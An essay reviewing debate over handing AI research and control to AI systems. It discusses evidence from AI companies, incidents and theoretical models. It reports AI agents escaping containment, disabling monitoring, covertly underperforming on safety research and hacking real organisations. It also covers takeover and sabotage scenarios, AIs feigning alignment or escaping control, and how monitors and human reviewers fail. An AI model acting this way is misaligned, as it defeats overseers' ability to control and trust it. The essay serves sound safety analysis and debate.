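A critic of Clymer's proposal said that every plan he had seen fails at the next step, in which researchers detect deceptive reasoning and train the AI until they no longer find any. They can't tell whether the training removed the deceptive reasoning or only hid it, so they can't improve their methods by trial and error, as engineers normally do.

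Clymer replied that researchers could keep a second detection tool out of the training. If they train against one tool and the other also finds less deception, the AI has probably become less deceptive. This partly answers the critic, but the second tool gradually loses its value. Each time researchers use it to choose between training methods, they favour AIs whose deception it happens to miss. A company with only a few tools might use them all up before it had a method it could trust. Clymer agreed that the work would be tricky and require constant suspicion, but still thought it was worth trying.

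Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI would have to be smarter than humanity's geniuses to solve alignment, and that nobody could trust such an AI before alignment was solved. They think a merely human-level AI would report that it had no way to solve the problem. Clymer answers that developers need only AIs they can trust with year-long research projects. He argues that thousands of these AIs working together could achieve far more than any one genius, and that their first projects would resemble the ones they were trained on.

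Another reader doubted that year-long projects would be so familiar. A researcher who works independently for a year has to solve unexpected problems and reconsider the purpose of the work. An AI that could do the same might also ask why it was working for people, and what would happen if it stopped. If so, even the first AI in the chain could pose the problem the chain is supposed to solve. Whether today's AIs show signs of this is partly an empirical question, which the next section takes up.

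If the company catches an AI scheming, Greenblatt and Larsen would have the company inform the public, keep records that would convince sceptics, and use the evidence to push for an international slowdown. They would also try to keep the AI from learning that anyone had noticed. But the government might not act even on good evidence, so they think the company must be ready to keep using AIs that are probably scheming.

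### Where the plan leads

After the handover, the AIs still have to prevent anyone else from building a misaligned superintelligence. Greenblatt and Larsen sketch four ways they could succeed:

- **Share the solution.** If the leader finds a cheap way to align much more capable AIs, it gives the method away. Competitors adopt it, and the world ends up with many aligned AIs.
- **Outrun everyone.** If alignment remains expensive, competitors may refuse to pay for it. The leader then has to stay ahead despite bearing a cost that they avoid.
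- **Regulate.** Governments bar competitors from building such AI, or make everyone use the safe method.
- **Sabotage.** The leader hacks its rivals or makes their AIs secretly loyal to itself. In the extreme case, the company takes over the world, perhaps through superhuman persuasion or by building an army.

These endings leave different people in charge. If a company's obedient AIs conquered the world, humans would still make the long-run decisions about values, as Greenblatt wants, but those humans might be a few executives.

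The roadmap also includes ways to avoid a handover. A responsible company could stop improving its AIs, let a rival overtake it, and offer its safety research to whoever took the lead. Greenblatt and Larsen think this may turn out to have been the morally right choice, though they don't expect chief executives to make it. People could also try to copy human brains into software and let those minds manage the situation at AI speed. This might take three to five years with powerful AIs and perhaps trillions of dollars, and Greenblatt considers it "almost hopeless" under Plan C.

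He and Larsen don't expect their main plan to be safe either. They write that "arguably the most likely outcome of this plan is misaligned AI takeover". This can be true even if AIs with a good start succeed 90% of the time, because the company might fail to give them one. To do so, it has to keep its AIs under control until the handover, avoid choosing schemers, and make sure the AIs have good enough judgement. If each of these has an 80% chance of going well given that the previous ones did, the AIs get a good start about half the time, and the whole plan succeeds 46% of the time.

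They recommend it anyway for a company that believes a less careful rival will otherwise build superintelligence first. If that belief is wrong, or if governments can stop the rival too, the company has much better options.

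## Do today's AI systems and companies meet the conditions for a handover?

Greenblatt's conditions for a good handover are that the AIs can do work people can't check, honestly try to do what people want, and don't seek power for themselves. Nobody has shown that today's systems meet them, but AI companies are already passing much of their own research to AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a paper for Apollo Research, gathers what the companies have disclosed about this. It defines the handoff as complete when AI agents develop their own successors and no person directs, carries out, reviews or authorises any of the work.

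They divide the process into doing the work, reviewing it and deciding what to do:

| Part | Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing | Share of Anthropic's new code that Claude wrote | Over 80% (May 2026) | Over 90% (November 2026) |
| Doing | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
| Doing | Days of agent work per day of human work at OpenAI | 3 (September 2026) | 5.7 (November 2026) |
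| Reviewing | Share of agent activity that reaches human safety reviewers | No figure | Under 0.01% at both companies |
| Deciding | Who approves the largest decisions | People | People |

### Doing the work

The May figure for code comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Before Claude Code launched in February 2025, the share was a few per cent. These figures measure volume, which can mislead. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic considers this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. OpenAI's ratio has the same weakness, since a day of agent work may achieve more or less than a day of human work. The ratio's September value comes from Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), and Apollo takes the November value from the second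 instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

The 26% figure is more informative because it concerns who runs a task. It comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which uses a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). At level 4, "AI leads", an agent completes most of a task from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve. Over 90% of the work Anthropic measured had reached at least level 3, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and none had reached level 5.

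A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 categories. Claude investigated how much AI contributed to each, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. The best-known figure for how much Anthropic relies on Claude is therefore Claude's own estimate. The rise since February is probably more reliable than the exact figure, if Anthropic graded both months the same way. The company plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures.

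### Reviewing the work

Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, or one to two in every thousand. About 50 of the flagged transcripts reach a person. These figures imply a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, and human safety reviewers read at most one in a million. Apollo calculates from OpenAI's disclosures that the company sent between 0.001% and 0.01% of its agents' coding sessions for review.

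These figures leave out the employees who use the agents and look at the results. Anthropic reports that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input, so people are still involved. But an engineer who checks whether a program works is not looking for signs of sabotage. OpenAI and Anthropic rely mostly on other AIs to look for those.

Apollo has tested both companies' automated monitors by planting failures for them to find. No company has published a similar test of its human reviewers, who are supposed to catch what the monitors miss. Reviewers could also fall behind. At 50 a week, they would need almost two years to review an incident that produced 5,000 serious flags, though a company would presumably assign more staff in an emergency. Even a quick response leaves the agents time to act. In one case OpenAI disclosed, its monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes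 and a person began looking three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the run.

### Deciding what to do

People still set OpenAI's research priorities, judge its results and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system, according to the first instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). But in its summary, Apollo infers from the 26% figure that companies are increasingly handing off safety assessments and deployment decisions. This doesn't follow, because people still approve the results at level 4. Later in the report, Pistillo and colleagues themselves call decision-making the least advanced of the three parts.

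A person's approval may not mean much, however. In an Anthropic trial, people chose the option their AI agent was secretly promoting 86% of the time. How worrying this is depends on how often they would have chosen it anyway. Kokotajlo's commenter described this kind of influence with the example of a president who makes every decision but relies on an AI's briefings.

Apollo writes that companies expect to complete the handoff in 2027 or 2028, citing a page by OpenAI and a newsletter by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The OpenAI page supports a weaker claim. OpenAI says it has built an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The automated researcher would "work under human supervision", so OpenAI could reach its target without completing a handoff in Apollo's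 sense.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an independent forecast with similar dates by the writer Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend in Anthropic's data. Todd expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027 and thinks near-full automation by the end of that year is plausible. He is forecasting what AI will be able to do, and people could still refuse to give it the authority to do it.

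So far, the order of events fits the prediction by Kokotajlo's group that companies would trust AI early and hand over decisions late.

### Why the last human steps come under the most pressure

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a process helps only as much as the remaining parts allow. If AI takes over a share *a* of the work and does it *s* times faster than people, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

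1 / [(1 − *a*) + *a*/*s*]

Suppose that a project would take people 100 days, and that AI works 30 times faster:

| Share automated | Days of human work | Days of AI work | Total days | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 1.7 | 51.7 | 1.9 times |
| 90% | 10 | 3 | 13 | 7.7 times |
| 99% | 1 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 23 times |
| 100% | 0 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 30 times |

When AI does 90% of the work, the 10% left to people takes 10 of the 13 days. Automating the first 1% of the work makes the project about 1% faster, while automating the last 1% makes it 30% faster. A company therefore gains most from removing people when few are left, and by then their jobs are likely to be review and approval.

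Anthropic has already begun handing some of its code review to AI. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at the company. Proposed changes now go through an automated Claude reviewer, which Anthropic estimates would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website.

But the same table shows that keeping some people can add little delay. If they do 1% of the work, the project takes one day longer than with full automation, which seems worth accepting for a chance to catch a disastrous mistake. If they do 10%, it takes almost four times as long as with full automation, which a company with a close rival might not accept. The calculation also leaves out the time experiments spend waiting for scarce chips, which removing people doesn't shorten.

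### How much faster is research already?

The most thorough outside estimate is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the change, and METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. It found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

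Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders can't check it. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that models' abilities relevant to AI R&D are becoming harder to measure.

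Even so, a doubling is more than some well-informed people expected. Greenblatt had predicted that AI would speed up progress by only 15% to 30% this year, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic had estimated that to double the company's overall pace, AI would have to boost its researchers' productivity by about ten times as much as it did then. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes that estimate and guesses that overall progress would double once AI made research labour about five times faster.

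If that guess and METR's estimate are both roughly right, Anthropic may have passed the point where AI triples the labour going into research, which is when Greenblatt and Larsen's plan ends its preparation stage. Its research speedup would still be below the range of 5 to 100 times, where Larsen expects the minimum level for a handover to lie.

Anthropic's warning system seems to have reacted late. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In an amended securities filing of November 2, Anthropic said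 that it might soon meet its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR, after reading METR's assessment, wrote that the company seemed to have crossed that threshold already.

### Can developers tell whether an AI is trustworthy?

The most detailed case that a developer's models are safe enough to use is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from very low in February (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). It argues that its models probably lack strong hidden abilities and that the misalignment it knows about is unlikely to cause great harm. It considers it "very unlikely" that severe misalignment affects a model's behaviour everywhere without anyone having noticed.

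Anthropic gives four reasons for that last claim: its experience with earlier models, experiments with training deliberately designed to go wrong, the training it used, and its tests of the finished models. Separately, two make hidden misalignment "unlikely" and the other two only "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify "very unlikely" if they are reasonably independent. But if models can recognise tests, the record of earlier models and the tests of the new ones could both be misleading in the same way. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations.

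In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agree that the risk was probably low as of July, but they attribute this mainly to the models' limited abilities and give less credit to safeguards and alignment training. They consider Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and are not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

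The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. But its reasoning matters for a handover, because an AI capable enough to run a safety programme would also be better at sabotaging one, so limited ability would no longer be a safeguard.

Passing alignment tests may be weak evidence that a model is aligned. Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a misaligned model, known as "Hacker-Opus", to seek reward. Apollo reports that standard alignment tests failed to distinguish it from Anthropic's normal models. The title of an earlier Anthropic study, *Pre-deployment Auditing Can Catch an Overt Saboteur*, is more hopeful, but a dangerous AI might hide its sabotage.

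Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is misaligned. If aligned models always pass a test and misaligned ones pass half the time, a pass lowers the chance to 11%. If misaligned models pass just as often as aligned ones, the chance stays at 20% no matter how many such tests the model passes.

Better tests of a model's behaviour during real work might help. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes tests in which models work on safety research in a simulated AI company, to see whether they sabotage the research. Some of the behaviour that Greenblatt and Larsen fear has already appeared outside simulations. Apollo cites OpenAI's reports that its own agents launched deployments with monitoring disabled and covertly underperformed on safety research tasks. METR wrote in May that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the "means,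 motive, and opportunity" to start small rogue deployments.

### What happened in the summer of 2026?

The most serious known incident is the swarm attack by OpenAI's agents that helped convince Amodei to call for slower progress. It also involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents got around the restrictions meant to contain them, and according to Amodei, individual agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei thinks every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it.

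Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents involving the company's own model, Claude. Testers told Claude that it was working in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet, where it broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic found three of the incidents in its first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts. After discovering the fourth, it searched about 481 million and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found no other cases as severe.

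Another incident is harder to blame on a configuration error. UK AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. The testers had switched off the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic includes in its general-release models.

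Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the company's incidents to poor operational security and to two flaws in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The incidents count against a handover, even though they are not clear evidence of scheming, since neither flaw requires a secret plan to take power. An AI that treats other people's property as an obstacle to winning a hacking exercise might treat a law, or an instruction from its overseers, the same way when running a company.

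### Can today's AIs do open-ended research?

AI is extremely good at research when there is a reliable way to check the answer. OpenAI resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, by running about 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours. The agents generated 130 billion tokens, which Apollo estimates would take one person roughly 4,000 years to read full-time. Nobody needed to read it all, because a computer could verify the proof.

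Safety research can sometimes be checked as well. Anthropic had a team of Claude agents study how well a weak AI can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in a total of 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

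AI agents are weaker when they have to choose their own goals. Anthropic reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its judgement about which goals to pursue. OpenAI claims only that its AI research intern can work on well-defined tasks under human direction.

Claude is getting better at tasks where people supply a goal but not a method. On the most open-ended coding problems at Anthropic, where the engineer wasn't sure what the answer would look like, another Claude model judged that it succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude traced the cause to a single debugging setting in about two hours, work that would normally take two or three days. A fix like that is easy to check by seeing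 whether the jobs stop crashing, but few questions of safety strategy can be settled with such a test.

Anthropic has some evidence that its models' research judgement is improving. It collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked various models what they would have done next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, rated the AI's suggestion above the researcher's 51% of the time when it came from the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time when it came from the best model of April 2026. This suggests that newer models are better at small research decisions, but it doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong. A handover would also require AI to judge which problems to spend months on, and Anthropic still thinks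 humans are better at that.

### What do the two sides infer?

The developers' best evidence is their record of finding and reducing problems. Anthropic reports substantial progress on tests in which earlier models resorted to blackmail, although its researchers found other harmful behaviour when they simulated a wider range of situations. Also, its search of 481 million transcripts suggests that incidents as bad as the four it found are rare. OpenAI says an automated AI researcher could also work on alignment. On this view, companies should keep using AI for research under human supervision, because each generation of AI helps with the work and gives them a better understanding of the next.

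Anthropic also thinks that AI can greatly speed up research before it acquires good judgement. It argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude already does this well. If so, a company could get much of the benefit of automation while people continued to choose the direction of research.

Pistillo and colleagues instead see "a significant chance" that a company will eventually hand its research to a misaligned AI unknowingly. That AI could then sabotage the tests of its successor and pass on its misalignment, so each generation would be more capable and still misaligned. They argue that this danger doesn't depend on full recursive self-improvement and could begin with today's systems. Mowshowitz thinks self-improvement would probably kill everyone if it arrives as quickly as the trend suggests.

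The companies' own scientists don't claim to be ready for a handover. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that uncertainty about alignment means "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has written that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree". They disagree with their critics mainly about whether to keep automating research while those problems are unsolved.

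Greenblatt would not rule out a handover because of today's failures if a developer had no way to get more time, but his plan still depends on months of testing and improving the AIs before they take charge. If a company gradually passes review and approval to AI because people are slowing the work down, it could complete the handover without ever doing that testing and improvement.

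## Why refuse a handover even to an aligned AI?

Many opponents of a handover would still refuse even if the testing were done and worked, and a developer had an AI that was honest, competent and not scheming. Some expect people to lose influence over their own institutions even if every AI does as it is told. Others fear that people would forget how to govern or be unable to undo a mistake, and some deny that anyone has the right to make this choice for everyone else.

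### Do institutions serve people because they need them?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the best-known of these arguments in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They observe that people influence companies, cultures and governments deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting products, but also without trying, because these institutions depend on human work and thought and can't survive if they neglect people too badly. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. AI could remove it and weaken deliberate influence too, even if every AI followed its instructions.

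The mechanism is clearest in the economy. For more than a century, about 60% of American GDP has paid for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people get that money from work. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, that income stops reaching workers, and companies gain less by making what people want. A company that insisted on human approval for every investment would lose business to one that let AI decide. Students and employers might also stop investing in a skill years before AI could fully replace it, which would speed up the replacement.

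People might be richer than they are today, through shares or government payments, even as their fraction of total spending shrank towards zero. In the worse case that Kulveit and colleagues describe, AIs outbid people for land and energy, and people can't afford necessities even though the economy is booming.

Culture has depended on people in a different way, because ideas used to spread only from person to person. An ideology that ruined its followers therefore tended to disappear with them. If AIs write, recommend and discuss most of what people read, an idea could spread among AIs no matter how much it harmed the people who held it. An early example is "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts entered the training data of later models. Other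 companies' models can now take on the character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because AIs reproduce it easily.

Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that "whoever controls all the AIs does not need humans". Governments now need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Rulers extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing troops. "Rentier states", which live on oil or similar revenue, depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. The same would be true of a government that lived on taxes from AI companies. If it also had AI police and soldiers, it would no longer have to worry about human ones refusing an order or siding with a revolution.

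Healthy institutions may not be able to correct the failing ones without creating new problems. If the state taxed AI profits to give everyone an income, for example, people would depend on the state for their living just as it stopped depending on them. The state could also restrict manipulative AI media, but it would then be deciding what its citizens may hear. Meanwhile, AI companies could spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades, to win laws and attitudes that favour still more automation. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that each loss of influence makes the others harder to prevent, and they admit that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping the process.

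### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, disputes this conclusion in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that income that stops going to workers goes to the people who own capital. Their AIs can invest it for them, and if AIs earned their own wages, governments could tax those at more than half. The owners would also keep their influence over culture because they would pay for it. He therefore expects power to become severely concentrated among people. He guesses that every human losing power even though developers have solved alignment is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

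Davidson's main argument is that only a few dozen people run the leading governments and AI companies. If alignment works, they can ask truthful AIs whether they are about to lose control, and they would have a strong incentive to make a deal that prevents it. He also thinks people can deal with a gradual problem as it develops, with better information and much more capable help than they have now.

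This is little comfort to most people. They would lose their influence either way, and it may matter little to them whether it goes to AIs or to a few hundred owners. Davidson agrees that this is a serious risk.

Defenders of the original argument reply that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it, and that people who live on investments, unlike workers, have no wages to fall back on if they lose their savings. They add that formal power can outlast real power. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, although he has no say in how the government spends them. But the history behind this example partly supports Davidson, because kings noticed they were losing power and fought to keep it. Parliament's supporters had to behead one and drive out another.

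The dispute also depends on whom a government's AIs would obey. If they served the institution, following its rules and protecting its interests, they might overrule every official in it, leaving no person in charge. If they served the president personally, he would gain powers that the constitution denies him. "Aligned" can describe either arrangement, so knowing that an AI is aligned is not enough to know who would rule.

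Davidson himself sketches the most convincing version of gradual disempowerment, in which the AIs don't seek power but are somewhat misaligned. About 20 companies develop AI, and hundreds more adapt it for customers. People who let their AIs pursue odd goals of their own get ahead of people who don't, and they adopt beliefs that justify it, such as that AIs deserve the resources or that nobody need care what happens in 20 years. Anyone who wants a truthful AI can still buy one, but fewer and fewer people do. Davidson doubts that this would last, because millions of AIs would be working on alignment and would probably either solve it or turn out to be dangerous. If he is right, gradual disempowerment is mainly an argument against handing control to AI that is almost aligned.

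Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the theory from a sociologist's point of view. He argues that it includes only the feedback that makes matters worse and leaves out the people who would organise to prevent a disaster. In his view, people act on what they expect. For example, depositors who wrongly believe their bank is failing can bring it down by withdrawing their money. The prospect of superintelligence could therefore cause a political upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the technology arrives.

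Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect strikes and protests to become less effective as employers and governments stop needing people. Together, the two arguments suggest that resistance would work best early on. If Jedlička is right, a smooth decline is less likely, but a violent conflict over AI would not necessarily leave people with more control.

### What happens when people no longer decide which AIs to copy?

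Competition could also change the AIs. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, treat families of AI models as populations under natural selection. Models "reproduce" when their revenue pays for more copies, and they vary because developers train them differently. The theory calls an AI aligned if it uses part of its resources to provide a service to people, whatever its motives, and self-directed if it uses everything to make more copies of itself.

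As long as people decide which AIs to deploy, they can penalise self-directed ones by allowing them fewer copies. Suppose an unpenalised, self-directed AI makes *m* copies. An aligned AI gives up a fraction *c* of that number by helping people, and a self-directed AI loses a fraction *π* to the penalty. The aligned AI then makes *m*(1 − *c*) copies and the self-directed one makes *m*(1 − *π*), so alignment spreads whenever *π* is greater than *c*.

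This assumes that people never make mistakes and that AIs can't cheat. Lo and Zhao also work through a case in which people misjudge 10% of AIs and helping them costs 10%. An AI can pay 15% to pass as aligned without helping, or 20% to copy itself where people have no control. The table shows how many copies each type makes, as a share of *m*:

| Penalty | Self-directed | Aligned | Pretends to be aligned | Escapes control | Which spreads |
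|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 | Self-directed |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 | Aligned |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 | Pretends to be aligned |

Aligned AIs do better than AIs that only pretend to be aligned only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. A heavier penalty backfires because aligned AIs sometimes receive it by mistake, while successful pretenders never do.

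Once copying no longer depends on people, the penalty disappears, but AIs that help people are still copied less. Suppose that helping people reduces an AI's copies by 5% per generation, that people treat all AIs alike, and that AI goes through 50 generations in one human generation. If half of the AIs start out fully aligned and half self-directed, the aligned share falls to about 7% within one human generation.

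People might slow this down by making themselves useful. AIs that share the same software or power supply can all fail together, and if people repair only the ones that helped them, AIs have a reason to help. That reason is weak when failures are rare. If a shared failure occurs in 2% of AI generations and helping sets an AI back 10%, AIs would help at most 20% of the time. They would stop helping altogether once they could repair themselves about a fifth as well as people can.

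Regular rewards work better, and full alignment can last if people reliably give helpful AIs enough extra reward to make up for what the AIs lose by helping. People can do that only while they control something AIs need, and Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose that control. Everyone also benefits from checking which AIs deserve the reward, but only the people who check bear the burden.

Supporters of a handover can object that these AIs never think about their successors. An AI that wanted what people want could foresee the problem and refuse to create self-directed versions of itself. The theory allows this, because selection can't spread a type of AI that doesn't exist. If the least aligned AI were still quite helpful, the population would never become less aligned than that one.

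Even if the AI in charge is aligned, somebody could create a worse one. An aligned AI that ran a single company couldn't prevent this, but a group of AIs that governments had authorised to police the copying of AIs might. Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions because most of the quantities are hard to estimate. Their calculation is most useful as a warning that aligning the first AIs in charge isn't enough if nobody controls what comes after them.

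### Can people oversee work they no longer do?

Keeping control of AI also requires people who can tell good work from bad. The commenter on *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* who warned that reviewing plans doesn't exercise the ability to make them added that people can judge difficult work because they have done similar work themselves. AI takes over the most expensive decisions first, and people acquired their judgement by making those decisions. The first reviewers could rely on experience from before the handover, but their successors would have none.

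Lo and Zhao model a version of this problem. People either keep skills that don't depend on AI, which puts them at some disadvantage in every generation, or rely on AI and leave no descendants if it fails. Over time, the share who stay independent settles at the chance that AI fails divided by the size of that disadvantage, up to 100%. The penalty that people can impose on self-directed AIs rises in proportion to this share.

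For example, suppose that independence costs 30%, that a fully independent population could impose a penalty of 50%, and that alignment costs AIs 20%:

| Chance that AI fails in a human generation | Share of people who stay independent | Penalty they can impose | Does alignment spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 50% | Yes |
| 12% | 40% | 20% | Borderline |
| 3% | 10% | 5% | No |

As AI becomes more reliable, people become less able to control it. Natural selection among people would take many generations to cause this loss of ability, but employers and schools could cause it much sooner by dropping expensive skills.

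Many plans keep a person in the loop to approve whatever the AI proposes. Suppose that 2% of the proposals are harmful, and that an official who can't understand them approves 95%, whether harmful or not. Then 2% of the approved decisions are still harmful. An official who understood enough to stop half of the harmful proposals would reduce this to about 1%. Requiring approval for decisions that nobody understands therefore does little more than delay them, and supporters of a handover see no reason to keep that step. Davidson thinks it may become reasonable to regard human decision-making as an inefficiency, and compares it to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions.

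In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman suggests a stricter rule, which is to build AIs that must ask a person for approval before any consequential action. The person would have to understand the reasons, benefits and drawbacks before agreeing. This would make approval meaningful if it worked, but the person would usually learn those reasons from the AI.

*The HITL Rubber Stamp Problem* (Pan, 2026) describes a Harvard Business School study of 228 evaluators. Those who saw an AI's recommendations were 19 percentage points more likely to side with it than a control group, and another 5 points more likely when the AI also explained its reasoning in prose. Pan concludes that better explanations made oversight worse, which follows only if the AI was wrong in the additional cases where people agreed with it. Still, the study suggests that a fluent explanation makes people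 more likely to agree with an AI.

An organisation could test whether its reviewers understand what they approve by including deliberately flawed proposals. It could also have people make some decisions from start to finish, even when AI would be quicker, much as pilots practise flying by hand. Both measures take time and would look wasteful if the AI performed well. Requiring human approval still has some value when the reviewer doesn't understand the plan, because the delay gives other people time to object, and a reviewer who can't improve on the plan can still refuse it and leave things as they are.

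### Could people take the decisions back?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reserves the term "permanent human disempowerment" for cases in which people lose both their influence over civilisation's future and every realistic way of restoring it. People can delegate a great deal to AI without reaching that point if they keep the right to decide, have something to replace the AI with, and maintain institutions that can change the arrangement. The danger is that they keep the legal right to decide but lose the replacement and the institutions.

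Handing over control is risky even if the AI is aligned, because the people it serves may be mistaken about what is good. An AI that had reliably pursued what Britain's rulers wanted in 1750 would have protected the slave trade. Kulveit and colleagues note that many past cultures would have found the modern Western ideal of individual freedom wrong or incomprehensible. Values have changed partly because each generation had to persuade the next, and some people refused to be persuaded. A powerful AI could preserve one generation's values indefinitely. Kokotajlo also expects very few distinct minds to be involved, since one to five companies might each run a million copies of only a few models. The values of about ten minds could then direct almost everything.

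One proposal is to make the AI pursue what people would want after reflection. In *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, Nardo expects this to be very hard, because the AIs would have to learn people's moral judgements, work out the values behind them, and find some consensus among conflicting values. Nardo would therefore give the first AIs only minimal goals, such as dealing with a rogue superintelligence, preventing coups and protecting people from superhuman persuasion. These AIs would stay at roughly human intelligence and put off projects such as settling space until people understood their own values better.

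People would be busy in the meantime advising the AIs on subjects the AIs had not mastered, perhaps including philosophy, and commenting on proposals for the future. Nardo imagines an AI that asks someone to choose between two options, then suggests an essay she would probably want to read first. It also tells her how much AI thinking about her mind went into the recommendation, so that she can judge whether the AI is manipulating her.

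Nardo also disputes the common assumption that everything would speed up after a handover. Aligned AIs might be as frightened by the pace of progress as people are, and slow it down within a couple of weeks. People would have failed to do this, but AIs might negotiate better, and rivals might trust them more because their code could be inspected. A reader replied that today's AIs are trained rather than hand-coded and can't interpret their own weights, so inspecting them may reveal little. Nardo concedes that progress might instead become much faster.

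The AIs might even hand decisions back. Nardo gives four possible reasons:

- They conclude that the handover was a mistake by people's own standards, perhaps because it lacked broad consent or because the outside risks were smaller than people had thought.
- They achieve their minimal goals and return control before the next phase.
- They can't go further without becoming more capable or entering unfamiliar situations, and can't make themselves trustworthy there.
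- They discover that they are misaligned, or that harmful values are spreading among them, but are still honest enough to step down.

The first three are plausible for an AI that is aligned and knows its limits. None of the four helps if the AI has misunderstood people's values and is confident that it hasn't. A corrigible AI is safer here, because it would return control when asked. But people would have to notice the mistake and want to correct it, and by then they might have learned most of what they knew from AI. Some of them would also have to be capable of taking over.

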